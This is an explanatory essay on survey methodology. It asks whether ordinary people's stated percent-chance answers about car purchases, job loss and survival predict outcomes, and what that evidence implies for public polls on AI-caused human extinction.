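# Do ordinary people's stated probabilities predict outcomes and behaviour, and does the evidence extend to extinction from AI?

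## What survey probabilities are and what it takes to validate them

Since the early 1990s economists have asked large samples of ordinary people to put numbers on the future. An interviewer names an event and asks for the percent chance, from 0 to 100, that it will happen. The number a person states is a *subjective probability*. Researchers have collected such numbers for death, job loss, burglary, income, inflation and share prices, and have compared many of them with what later happened and with what people later did. Pollsters have also put questions of this kind to the public about human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. Two questions set side by side show the difficulty:

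- What is the percent chance that you will live to be 75 or older?
- What is the percent chance that AI will cause the extinction of humanity by 2100?

Both questions call for the same sort of answer, but living to 75 is a *resolvable event*, one that researchers can later check and compare with the answers. Each respondent also has a separate outcome, because some reach 75 and others die earlier, so a survey of ten thousand people eventually yields ten thousand tests.

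Everyone shares the same outcome on extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare the answers with the outcome. If it hasn't happened by 2100, the survivors will learn very little about whose answers were better. Survival would be 99% likely if the true chance of extinction were 1%, and 80% likely if it were 20%, so survival favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.24. Confidence in the extinction answers therefore has to come from people's record on events whose outcomes can be checked, or from how people act.

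### Belief or mood

On the *expressive view*, people state a probability to express a feeling, an attitude or an allegiance, not to report how likely they believe the event is. There are good reasons for this view. The plainest is that a survey respondent who believes the probability is 5% loses no money by saying 40%.

Researchers can in principle reward people for reporting their beliefs honestly. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes a simple scheme in which the reward shrinks with the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a person who believes the chance is *p* and answers *r*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. A person who believes 5% and says 40% faces an expected penalty of 0.17, against 0.0475 for the honest answer.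 This assumes that people care only about the average payoff and can work out which answer maximises it. The scheme also requires someone to verify the outcome, which surveys can seldom do and which, as Manski notes, is impossible even in principle for some events. It could not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to verify the event or pay the reward.

Accuracy is easier to reward for inflation forecasts, and payment makes a large difference to them. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election and promised some of them up to $10, payable a year later, for accurate inflation forecasts. The promise shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts by about 70%. That such a small sum removed most of the disagreement suggests that unpaid answers don't always reflect what people think.

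The remoteness of extinction also supports the expressive view. Manski found that answers are mostly coherent and sensible when the question concerns a well-defined event that matters in the respondent's own life. Extinction by 2100 is neither well defined nor part of daily life for most people. Respondents who dread an event but are asked only how likely it is may give a high number to express their worry. Teenagers may have done something similar in a US youth survey begun in 1997, in which respondents aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before 20 at 20.3% on average, while the historical death rate was 0.4%. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, speculated that they had confused how likely death was with how bad it would be.

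The rival view is that people have a rough sense of how likely an event is and base the number they report on it, with some loss of information. They need not think in percentages, since people can express the same belief as a best guess, a phrase such as "fairly likely" or a percent chance. Manski stresses that being able to use a format does not prove that people reason or decide in it. The teenagers' answers about finishing school, finding work, being arrested or becoming parents also support this view, because they were largely sensible against the historical record. Respondents who were only expressing a mood should have done badly on all of these questions.

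Most defenders of either view can accept that an answer may be part estimate and part dread. The mixture may differ between a question about one's job and a question about human extinction.

### From buying plans to percentages

Economists were late to ask people about their expectations, and for decades they taught students to believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for the scientific basis of this rule and found only a 1946 critique of interviews with businessmen about their costs and revenues, and a dispute in the 1950s over consumer surveys that the Federal Reserve Board was funding. In 1955 a committee appointed by the Board doubted that vague verbal answers about household finances predicted much, and later work supported this doubt. Economists then concluded, much more broadly, that all data on expectations were suspect.

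Juster, one of the sceptics about the verbal questions, also found an alternative to them. His *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966) proposed that statements of intention are implicit probability statements, and that a household says "yes, we plan to buy a car" when its chance of buying passes some threshold. A household with a 30% chance and a household with no chance may both say "no", so the survey can't distinguish them. Juster also suspected that some respondents report what they would like to do rather than what they are likely to do, which is an early form of the worry about expressive answers.

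In July 1964, the US Census Bureau ran the test by re-interviewing some 800 households, most of them within days of their answering its regular survey of buying intentions. Interviewers showed them a card with eleven steps, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", and asked how likely they were to buy a car within six, twelve and twenty-four months. An earlier trial near Detroit had put a number only on the middle step, "50-50", and answers had clustered there. With words and odds on every step, they no longer did.

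In January 1965 interviewers returned to record purchases. Among the households were 300 that had told the intentions survey they had no plans to buy, and these had bought 32 cars all the same. Juster could now divide them by their stated chances:

| Households with no plan to buy | Number | Cars bought | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave zero chance for all three periods | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| Gave some chance for at least one period | 120 | 24 | 20% |

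Across the whole sample, stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying as intentions did. When Juster put both measures into one regression, intentions had no remaining association with car purchases. But for refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances, intentions still helped to predict purchases. Among households that planned to buy a car, the six-month probability scale barely distinguished buyers from non-buyers, perhaps because a strike that autumn had cut the supply of new cars. Buying a car is close to the easiest kind of event to forecast, since the respondent helps to decide whether it happens.

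Market researchers took up the idea, but economists did not pursue it for a quarter of a century. Manski's 2004 article gives the fullest argument that they should have. His main point is that choices alone cannot reveal what people believe, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes a division of a sum such as $10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have interpreted as a preference for fairness. But a proposer who cares only about money would also offer half if they believed that an offer of *c* dollars had a *c*/(10 − *c*) chance of acceptance, reaching certainty at $5. Their expected gain would be (10 − *c*) × *c*/(10 − *c*) = *c*, which rises until the offer reaches $5. Manski combines two sets of preferences with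 three sets of beliefs, and four of the six resulting types of proposer split the money evenly.

Economists had usually avoided this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the objective probabilities they face. Manski thought this implausible in most settings. A teenager estimating the returns to college faces the same inference problem as the labour economists who study those returns, and the economists disagree. If researchers can neither infer beliefs from choices nor safely assume them, they have to ask people what they believe. Asking for a percent chance also puts the answers on a fixed scale, whereas one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely".

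Surveys had already begun asking people for probabilities by the time Manski wrote. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a US survey that follows the same older adults over time, has included probability questions since it began in 1992. A national Survey of Economic Expectations, which Manski designed with Jeff Dominitz, followed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run a monthly Survey of Consumer Expectations since 2013.

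### Ranking and level

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which survey answers predict what researchers later observe. This may be an outcome, such as whether people who gave themselves poor odds of reaching 75 died sooner, or a behaviour, such as whether they retired earlier.

Stated probabilities can be checked against behaviour without waiting to see whether the event happens, so this check can be used for extinction. Manski describes the evidence from such checks as mainly positive, with studies of retirement, crime, contraception and the choice of a college major. As in the ultimatum game, however, behaviour also depends on preferences and means. Someone who sincerely gives extinction a 20% chance but sees nothing useful to do about it may behave the same way as someone who gives it no chance.

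Accuracy about outcomes has two parts, and stated probabilities can have one without the other. *Calibration* means that the probabilities match how often events happen, so about 20% of the events that people give a 20% chance occur. *Discrimination* means that people who experience an event had given it a higher probability than people who don't.

Suppose that 100 workers state their chance of losing their job within a year, and 10 of them lose it. Those 10 had said 30% on average, and the other 90 had said 15%. The mean answer is (10 × 30 + 90 × 15)/100 = 16.5%, against a true rate of 10%. The ranking is informative and the level is too high. To see what this can look like answer by answer, let every worker have said either 5% or 55%, in numbers that reproduce those averages:

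| Stated chance | Workers | Lost their job | Share who lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 5 | 6.5% |
| 55% | 23 | 5 | 21.7% |

Workers who said 55% lost their jobs more than three times as often as workers who said 5%, though far fewer than 55% of them did. An employer or statistician could find these answers useful without taking them literally. Answers can also match the overall rate of job loss without distinguishing between workers. If all 100 workers had said 10%, they would have been exactly right about the overall rate, but their answers would not have shown who was at risk.

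Juster's car buyers are a real example of this split, but their stated chances were too low on average. The mean stated chance of buying within six months was 12% and the actual rate was 17%, although the strike should have pushed purchases below the forecast. In the Detroit trial, the mean was 17% and the rate was 22%, but purchase rates still ranged from above 80% among the most confident households to below 10% among the least confident.

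Once outcomes are known, a researcher can correct the level of the answers. In the job example, dividing the answers by 1.65 makes their mean match the outcomes. Researchers can't make this correction for extinction, where the level is what a reader of a poll wants to know.

Following the same people over time tests both whether their stated probabilities are at the right level and whether individual answers are informative. Where that is too expensive, researchers compare the average answer in one sample with the rate of events in a later sample or in historical records. This tests the level for the group but doesn't show whether individual answers were informative. Manski reports such a comparison from the Survey of Economic Expectations. In 1994, men in the labour force put their chance of lacking health insurance a year later at 15% on average, and in a new sample of men in 1995, 15%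 reported lacking it. For burglary, the average stated chance was 16% among men and 17% among women, while the reported rates were 5% and 3%.

### Reading hits and misses

Suppose the expressive view were true in its pure form, so that the numbers voiced gloom or cheer and had no connection with the respondent's own prospects. Then in a large sample the people who later lost their jobs would have given the same average answer as the people who kept them. A gap that is too large for chance rules this out. (With only ten job losses, chance could still produce a fair-sized gap, so real studies need far larger samples.)

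This inference has a limit, because a person's mood can reflect a real risk. A worker who has watched half the department leave may answer "40%" only to express anxiety, but that anxiety would still predict dismissal. An answer can therefore contain information about an event even if the respondent doesn't believe that exact number. Researchers can partly address this problem by checking whether answers vary with the specific facts that affect the risk. Hurd and McGarry (1995), in *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, found that HRS respondents who smoked gave lower chances of survival, in line with actual mortality. Researchers can also compare answers across questions. General gloom should have inflated the answers about health insurance as well as those about burglary, but the health insurance answers were not inflated.

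A failed prediction proves less than a successful one about whether people believe their answers, because a sincere belief can be wrong. A person who learns about crime mainly from television news may honestly think burglary is three times as common as it is. Even a correct belief can look wrong when a shock hits everyone at once. If each worker rightly reports a 10% chance of dismissal and a recession then doubles the number of dismissals, the workers will seem to have been wrong. And if everyone faces the same risk, even perfectly informed and honest answers will not discriminate between people who experience the event and people who don't, because no one has grounds for a higher answer than anyone else. To tell an honest mistake from an expression of feeling, researchers need other evidence, such as whether answers change when people are paid for accuracy and whether people act on what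 they say.

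## Asking for a probability and reading the raw answers

How researchers ask for a probability changes the answers they get, sometimes by a huge factor. The raw answers also need interpreting before anyone compares them with outcomes, since two people who both say 50 may mean different things.

### Choosing the question

Researchers must first choose whether to ask for likelihoods in words or numbers. The General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, has asked workers whether they are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their job within a year. Manski points out that even one person may use the same phrase differently for different events. If 10% of the workers who say "not too likely" lose their jobs, nobody can tell whether their answers were well calibrated.

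Verbal questions may still predict behaviour better than percentage scales. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites evidence of this from flu vaccination. The researchers therefore had homeowners rate the chance of a flood in seven categories, and also asked for a more precise estimate to measure over- and underestimation. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, likewise found that a non-numerical measure of risk best predicted people's intentions, but stories about single cases also swayed that measure most. Verbal answers may pick up more of the feeling that moves people to act, which would make them a worse guide to belief. They also don't give a numerical probability, which a poll on extinction needs.

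The HRS first used a scale from 0 to 10, which is easier to explain, and later moved to one from 0 to 100. Most people make little use of the extra precision. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, counted the answers to the HRS probability questions from 2002 to 2014. When workers gave their chance of losing their job within a year, only about 13% of the answers were numbers that a 0–10 scale would have ruled out, such as 2, 5 or 25. But most of those were near the ends of the scale, where rounding matters most. Someone who believes the chance is 3% has to choose between 0 and 10% on the shorter scale.

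Some surveys first explain probability or let respondents practise. Carman and Kooreman (2010), in *Flu Shots, Mammogram, and the Perception of Probabilities*, followed the Survey of Economic Expectations in opening with a short explanation of probability. In *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, parents practised by colouring squares in a grid of 100 to show a bad driver's chance of an accident (33 in 100) and a careful driver's chance (1 in 100). When asked which driver had the lower chance, 11% chose the wrong one and needed more explanation. That is a large share for such an easy comparison, and a survey without a practice question would not have detected their misunderstanding. However, respondents may take practice examples as a hint about how large their own answer should be.

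Researchers also need to choose the time horizon carefully. In the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, the target age depends on the respondent's age (*Biopsychosocial predictors of perceived life expectancy*). People aged 65 or under give their chance of living to 75, people aged 70 to 74 their chance of living to 85, and people aged 75 to 79 their chance of living to 90. For respondents between 65 and 84, the target is therefore 10 to 15 years away. The outcome is uncertain at that distance, and researchers don't have to wait decades to observe it, but the drawback is that people of different ages answer different questions.

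Over a short horizon, the probability of a rare event can be smaller than the lowest non-zero answer on the scale. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% in every year, it would be about 7% by 2100, 1% over ten years and 0.1% over one year. A respondent who believed this could give the first two answers in whole percents but not the third.

Finally, researchers must decide whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. In the HRS, 2% of workers gave no answer when asked about losing their job, and 4% of respondents gave none when asked about living to 75. The share was 16% for whether mutual funds would rise over the next year and 28% for whether they would rise faster than the cost of living over ten years. Offering "don't know" spares people from inventing a number, but it lets people with a rough idea avoid the effort of giving one. Those who still give a number probably know more about the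 subject than the general public. Without the option, some of those who have no idea will give a number anyway, often 50. A sensible compromise is to ask for a number first and then ask how the respondent arrived at it.

### Rounding

Answers to percent-chance questions pile up at round numbers, above all 0, 50 and 100. Researchers call this *heaping*. The HRS counts from 2002 to 2014 show how strong it is and how much it varies with the question (rows may not add to 100 because of rounding):

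| Percent chance of | No answer | 50 | 0 or 100 | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 39% | 13% | 1% |
| Losing one's job within a year | 2% | 13% | 41% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| A US depression within ten years | 7% | 23% | 15% | 40% | 14% | 1% |
| Mutual funds rising within a year | 16% | 25% | 9% | 38% | 12% | 1% |

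A single round answer doesn't show how coarsely a person rounds, so Manski and Molinari's *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) proposed looking at the same person's answers to other questions. Suppose three people all put their chance of living to 75 at 50%. One has answered other health questions with 35 and 85, so she seems to round to the nearest 5, and her 50 stands for a belief between 47.5% and 52.5%. Another has used 20 and 70 but never a number ending in 5, which suggests a range from 45% to 55%. The third has only ever said 0, 50 or 100. If he means his 50 as a probability at all, it could stand for anything from 25% to 75%. Researchers can then analyse these ranges instead of the stated numbers.

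Few people are like the third respondent. In each HRS wave between 2002 and 2014, about 4 to 6% of respondents used only 0, 50 and 100 across all the questions they answered. So most people who say 50 to one question use the rest of the scale on others.

Rounding habits also persist to some degree. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories, from those who answered nothing to those who gave the least rounded numbers. Of the people interviewed in both 2002 and 2014, 78% fell into the same or a neighbouring category both times. Judging by the overall shares, about 69% would have done so even if their habits in the two years had been unrelated, because most people fall into one of two neighbouring categories.

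The three economists pooled the waves, which gave them more than 100 answers from the average respondent, and found that many people round differently in different parts of the scale. About half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the reverse. For example, someone may say 2 or 5 for unlikely events but only 40, 50 or 70 for the rest. Her 2 then probably means between 1.5% and 2.5%, while her 50 may mean anything from 45% to 55%. Respondents with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less across the whole scale.

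This method's weakness is that it treats one precise answer as evidence that the person's other answers on the same topic are fairly precise too. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, objects that someone may have a definite view on one question and none on the next, and that an answer of 30 or 85 can be as uninformative as a 50.

People round for different reasons. When a household survey asked people why they had given round numbers, only about 14% said they wanted to convey uncertainty. More said the round number was what they expected, or that it made answering simpler. Others have no single number in mind. They may believe only that a chance lies between 10% and 40%, which economists call an *imprecise probability*. Manski and Molinari suggested letting people give a range, and when the HRS later did this for the chance of developing dementia, nearly half of respondents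 had a range in mind. If a survey requires a single number, these people's answers look as definite as everyone else's.

### What 50 means

Surveys that asked about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found a cluster of answers at 50 that made little sense as estimates. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced it to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use in conversation to mean that they have no idea. When asked to fill in a blank, some respondents write 50 to mean the same thing. The cluster disappeared when they offered a scale with the possible answers marked on it. People who believed the chance was 50% could still have marked 50, so its disappearance suggests that many of the original 50s were not estimates. Juster's car buyers had behaved similarly when he put words and odds on every step of his card.

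Asking people what they meant by their answers gives more direct evidence. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then to say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People chose "don't know" more often for 50 than for other numbers, and respondents with little education or poor number skills were especially likely to use 50 to mean they didn't know. The numbers people marked "don't know" were also less closely related to age, disease and visits to specialists, so they carried less information about the respondents' risks, though not necessarily none.

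In 2008 the HRS asked a similar follow-up question to people who gave a 50% chance that mutual fund shares would rise. They could say either that a rise and a fall were about equally likely or that they were unsure about the chances. Researchers studying share-price expectations then excluded those who were unsure. For questions about survival, deaths among the HRS respondents who answered 50 provide another check, because people with no idea of their own prospects should die at roughly the average rate for their age.

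Gouret found a way to detect empty answers without a follow-up, using questions from the Survey of Economic Expectations about a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund. The interviewer first asked for the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth in a year, and then for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts. If a respondent said $600 and $1,100, the interviewer would next ask for the chance that the investment would be worth more than $500. Since $500 is below the lowest amount she thought possible, her answer should be close to 100. If she says 50, her two answers can't come from the same beliefs.

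By this test, at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. The share is probably lower for other questions, because in 70% of cases here the first amount was no higher than the respondent's own minimum, so a thoughtful person would seldom have had reason to say 50. But Gouret also found that 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers. The rest were mostly other round numbers, so a follow-up question asked only of people who say 50 would miss them.

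It is harder to decide what to do with the suspect 50s. Dropping them all throws away some real estimates. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, considered redistributing the excess over the rest of the scale, but this requires an assumption about what people with no idea would otherwise have said. A different format can avoid part of the problem. In *Consumption and income expectations during Covid-19*, respondents spread their probability over seven ranges of income or spending growth, and their answers did not cluster at 50. This format works for a quantity such as income, but extinction either happens or it doesn't, so it can't be divided into ranges.

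### Chances below 1%

Someone who believes an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance cannot say so in whole percentages. They must answer 0%, which rules the event out, or 1%, which is 100 times too high. An answer of 0% is also ambiguous, because a person who rounds to the nearest 10% may give it while believing the chance is 4%.

Mistaken answers also push the average up when true beliefs are near zero, because there is little room to err downwards. Suppose 10% of respondents misunderstand a question and answer at random, averaging 50%. If everyone else reports a belief of 1%, the mean rises to 5.9%, whereas if everyone else reports 50%, the mean stays at 50%.

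Risks this small come up in ordinary health surveys. Carman and Kooreman asked Dutch adults about flu, which kills about 0.13% of elderly people. Respondents had some sense of which factors raise a risk but a very poor sense of how large the risks were. Their stated probabilities still predicted who later got a flu shot far better than estimates based on medical statistics did.

One remedy is a *magnifier scale*, which enlarges the stretch between 0 and 1% and divides it into finer steps. When researchers asked people for their chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets, the median answer was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary scale and 1 in 100,000 on a magnifier scale. Answers about likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, did not change. The two scales were about equally valid, reliable and easy to use.

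According to *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005), the magnifier scale was meant to bring down inflated estimates of unlikely health events, but lower answers aren't necessarily better. People may give tiny answers just because the scale has so much room for them. A better test is whether the finer answers predict anything. In *Assessing small non-zero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) tested this by asking people for their chance of catching swine flu, and of dying from it if they did. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people then said 0, and the revised answers better predicted attitudes and self-reported behaviour, so some of the original zeros had hidden differences that mattered to what people did.

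Researchers can also ask for frequencies instead of percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for presenting chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against the "1 in x" form. Readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. People also found it very hard to give answers in this form.

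The answer format can greatly change the probability people give for extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) presented a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophes. The institute also surveyed the public. The median answer for the chance of human extinction was 5% when it asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds, a 750,000-fold difference. An institute employee wrote in the discussion following the announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

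The odds version also included more examples of very improbable events, so the switch from percentages to odds may not explain the whole difference. Either way, few of these respondents can have had a settled number in mind. Many may have believed only that extinction was unlikely and chosen a number that seemed low compared with the examples. That belief could still be sincere, but neither median measures it with any precision.

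### Reading the whole distribution

Suppose 85% of the people in a poll say the chance of extinction is 1%, and the other 15% say 50% because they have no idea. The mean is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 50 = 8.35%. Nobody gave an answer near 8%, and 7.5 of the 8.35 percentage points come from people who had no estimate. The median is 1%. If the share with no idea doubled to 30%, the mean would rise to 15.7% and the median would still be 1%. The median would jump to 50% only if more than half the people in the poll had no idea.

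A minority of 50s that don't reflect real beliefs therefore distorts the mean but not the median. However, the median doesn't solve the problem of a coarse scale. If the 85% said 1 because it was the smallest number available above zero, the median would be the same whether they believed the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. It would also be the same if the other 15% sincerely thought extinction as likely as not, so a report of the median alone would leave out that about one person in seven held an alarming belief.

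The mean hides at least as much, since very different polls can produce the same one:

| Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 85% say 1, 15% say 50 | 8.35% | 1% |
| 65% say 8, 35% say 9 | 8.35% | 8% |
| 91.65% say 0, 8.35% say 100 | 8.35% | 0% |

People in the second poll broadly agree that the risk is modest, while in the third a small group is certain of extinction and the rest rule it out. The distribution of answers about AI extinction therefore matters more than any average. A pollster should publish the share of respondents who gave each answer, including 0, 1 and 50, and the share who gave no answer. The distribution doesn't show whether people who answered 50 meant a 50% chance or "I don't know", so the pollster also has to ask them.

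## Checking survival answers against deaths

Researchers have tested survival questions more thoroughly than any other percent-chance question. Death is well defined, and official records show when it happened. Most later studies build on Hurd and McGarry (2002), *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*. They followed up in 1994 on 11,090 HRS respondents aged 46 to 65 who had answered for themselves in 1992. They compared the average answers with official death rates, checked whether people changed their answers after bad news, and compared the answers of those who died with those of the survivors.

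### Averages and bad news

A *life table* lists the share of people of each age and sex who die within a year. Multiplying the yearly survival rates gives the chance of living from, say, 55 to 75. For the HRS respondents born between 1931 and 1941, the comparison looks like this:

| Chance of living to | Stated in 1992 | 1990 life table |
|---|---|---|
| 75, everyone | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| 75, women | 66.3% | 74.6% |
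| 75, men | 62.2% | 59.4% |
| 85, everyone | 42.7% | 34.9% |
| 85, women | 46.0% | 43.8% |
| 85, men | 38.8% | 24.2% |

The overall average stated probability of living to 75 was close to the life-table figure, but only because women were too pessimistic and men slightly too optimistic. Hurd and McGarry suggest that people judge by the deaths of both men and women around them and don't adjust enough for their own sex.

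The answers for the two ages also imply too high a chance that someone who reaches 75 will live to 85. Dividing 42.7 by 64.5 gives 66%, whereas the life table gives 52%.

Individual answers also responded to news. About 115 respondents learned between the two interviews that they had cancer, and this lowered their stated chance of living to 75 by about 11 percentage points. If a respondent's mother died before the age of 75, the respondent's own stated chance fell by 12 points for living to 75 and by 20 points for living to 85. If she died between 75 and 85, the chance of living to 85 fell by 8 points but the chance of living to 75 barely changed, whereas grief alone should have lowered both. These estimates are rough because there were few deaths.

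A parent's death had no detectable effect on how people rated their current health, so they seem to have revised their view of the future without feeling less healthy.

Other reactions look more emotional. The death of a spouse lowered people's stated chance of living to 75 by 9 points, although spouses are not usually blood relatives, while the death of a brother or sister had no effect. The reaction to a spouse's death may still be partly justified, because some research finds that bereavement raises the risk of dying.

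Former smokers made a different mistake. They gave themselves the same chance of reaching 75 as people who had never smoked, but their death rate was about 53% higher after allowing for other risks. They probably believed that quitting had removed the danger, since it is hard to see what feeling their answers could have expressed instead.

### Who had died by 1994

By the second interview, 183 people had died, 10,642 were alive, and Hurd and McGarry could not find out what had happened to the other 265. Those who died had put their chance of living to 75 at 45% on average, compared with 65% for the survivors. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, so it rules out the pure form of the expressive view.

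Death rates fell almost steadily as the stated chance of survival rose from 10% to 100%. People who said 0% died at a higher rate than any group except those who said 10%. Most of them therefore seem to have meant that their chance was low, though a few may have misunderstood the question or picked an easy number.

About 21% of respondents answered 50%, and they died at about the same rate as people who answered between 30% and 70%. They may have rounded from nearby numbers, but people with no idea of their chances of survival would also die at a middling rate.

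*Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (Elder, 2007) repeated the check with deaths up to 2004. People who had said 50% again fell in the middle, dying more often than every group with a higher answer and less often than every group with a lower one. People who had said 100% died more often than any other group above 50%, even though their answer was the highest. More than a tenth of them had died by 2004, almost all before reaching 75.

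A gap between the dead and the living might only repeat what a statistician could work out from other survey questions. Hurd and McGarry therefore fitted a *logistic regression*, which relates the odds of dying to several factors at once:

log(odds of dying) = *a* + *b* × (stated chance of living to 75) + terms for age, sex, income, wealth, schooling, smoking and diseases

They estimated *b* at −1.031, which means that a person who said 0% had odds of dying about 2.8 times (*e* to the power 1.031) those of an otherwise similar person who said 100%. The difference for smoking was slightly smaller, with smokers' odds 2.4 times those of people who had never smoked.

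When Hurd and McGarry added people's ratings of their own health, on a five-point scale from excellent to poor, the coefficient shrank to −0.598. These ratings therefore accounted for not quite half of the association. The rest may reflect *private information*, meaning things people know about their own case that a statistician with the survey data does not. For example, a respondent knows how bad her heart disease is, while the regression only includes whether she has it. The standard error was 0.260, so the remaining association could be anywhere from almost nothing to larger than the original estimate.

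The regression as a whole predicted deaths poorly. Its *pseudo R-squared*, which measures how much better it fits the data than a model that gives everyone the same risk, was only 0.025. That figure slightly overstates the failure, because this version of the measure can't go much above 0.15 for deaths this rare, even with perfect predictions. But 0.025 is still only about a sixth of that maximum, and most of it came from facts such as age and cancer. Adding the stated chances raised the pseudo R-squared by just 7%.

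Survival answers therefore predict deaths only modestly. People whose stated chance of reaching 75 was 10 percentage points lower had a two-year risk of death about 0.16 points higher, which would raise an average person's risk from 1.6% to just under 1.8%. That difference helps in comparing thousands of people but is nearly useless for identifying who will die. At least half of those who died within two years had given themselves a 50% or better chance of reaching 75.

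### Following people to 75

Two years of deaths can show whether people who gave lower answers were more likely to die, but not whether their stated chances of reaching 75 were accurate. Smith, Taylor and Sloan later had more years of data, from four waves of the HRS, and concluded in *Longevity Expectations and Death* (2001) that the answers predicted individual deaths reasonably well. People also lowered their answers after serious illnesses and new physical limitations, as they should.

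*Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?* (Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues, 2017) compared people's stated chances of living to 75 with whether they did. It used interviews and death records to follow 6,758 people who were 54 to 65 in 1992. Their average answer was 64%, and 73% of them reached 75. Men gave an average answer of 63%, and 68% survived. Women gave an average of 65%, and 78% survived.

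The close match between the average answer and the 1990 life table was partly luck. Death rates fell after 1990, and people had not allowed for this decline.

Earlier evidence suggested that women's pessimism might be justified. *Using Subjective Expectations to Forecast Longevity* (Perozek, 2008) found that the 1992 answers had predicted an unusual change in official forecasts. By 2004, the Social Security actuaries had raised their life expectancy forecasts for men of this generation and lowered them for women, narrowing the gap. The survival records only partly support the 1992 answers. Men's and women's chances of reaching 75 ended up about 10 points apart, which is less than the 15 points in the 1990 table but far more than the 2 points in the answers.

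The answers also ranked people less accurately over this longer period. Survivors had given answers only 9 points higher than those who died, compared with 20 points in the two-year test. This is probably because many people who died within two years were already ill when they answered. In randomly chosen pairs of one survivor and one person who died, the survivor had given the higher answer about 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

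Bago d'Uva and colleagues also calculated the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better. The respondents scored 0.259. If everyone had said 50%, the score would have been 0.250, and if everyone had said 73% it would have been 0.198. A breakdown of the score shows how answers that contain real information can still do worse than a coin toss:

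| Part of the Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who would survive | 0.198 |
| Average answer too low | +0.008 |
| Answers higher among survivors | −0.036 |
| Variation in answers that goes with survival | +0.002 |
| Variation in answers unrelated to survival | +0.088 |

The variation unrelated to survival worsened the score by more than twice as much as the information in the answers improved it. Someone who knows the outcomes can undo much of that damage by shrinking the answers towards the average. These figures imply that, on a straight-line fit, an answer 10 points higher went with a survival rate only 2 points higher. People who said 20% had about a 64% chance of surviving, and people who said 80% had about a 76% chance. Giving everyone the same number scores 0.198, and the corrected answers would improve on that only slightly, to 0.194.

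The answers did better as a guide to differences between groups:

| Education | Men: stated | Men: survived | Women: stated | Women: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 58% | 61% | 59% | 69% |
| High school diploma | 63% | 68% | 65% | 80% |
| Some college | 66% | 69% | 71% | 84% |
| College degree | 69% | 79% | 74% | 86% |

More educated groups expected to live longer and did live longer. But individual answers were least accurate among the least educated, with Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.31 for men and 0.32 for women, compared with 0.22 and 0.18 for college graduates. The least educated group's survival was harder to predict because their survival rate was closer to 50%, but their answers also contained about twice as much variation unrelated to survival. Among women without a high school diploma, the answers hardly distinguished those who survived from those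 who died.

A second sample, interviewed in 1996, had taken tests of memory and mental functioning. In the lowest-scoring quarter of women, 16% said they had no chance of reaching 75, compared with 5% in the highest-scoring quarter. But 73% of the lowest-scoring women reached that age. Some of the women who answered zero may have had trouble with the question.

English respondents were even more pessimistic. O'Dea and Sturrock linked answers in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing to mortality data. Their main figures, reported in Retirement Income Journal's *Survival pessimism dulls the appetite for annuities*, show that people in their early sixties underestimated their chance of reaching 75 by more than 25 percentage points, and people in their early seventies their chance of reaching 85 by more than 15. Those in their late eighties tended to overestimate how long they would live.

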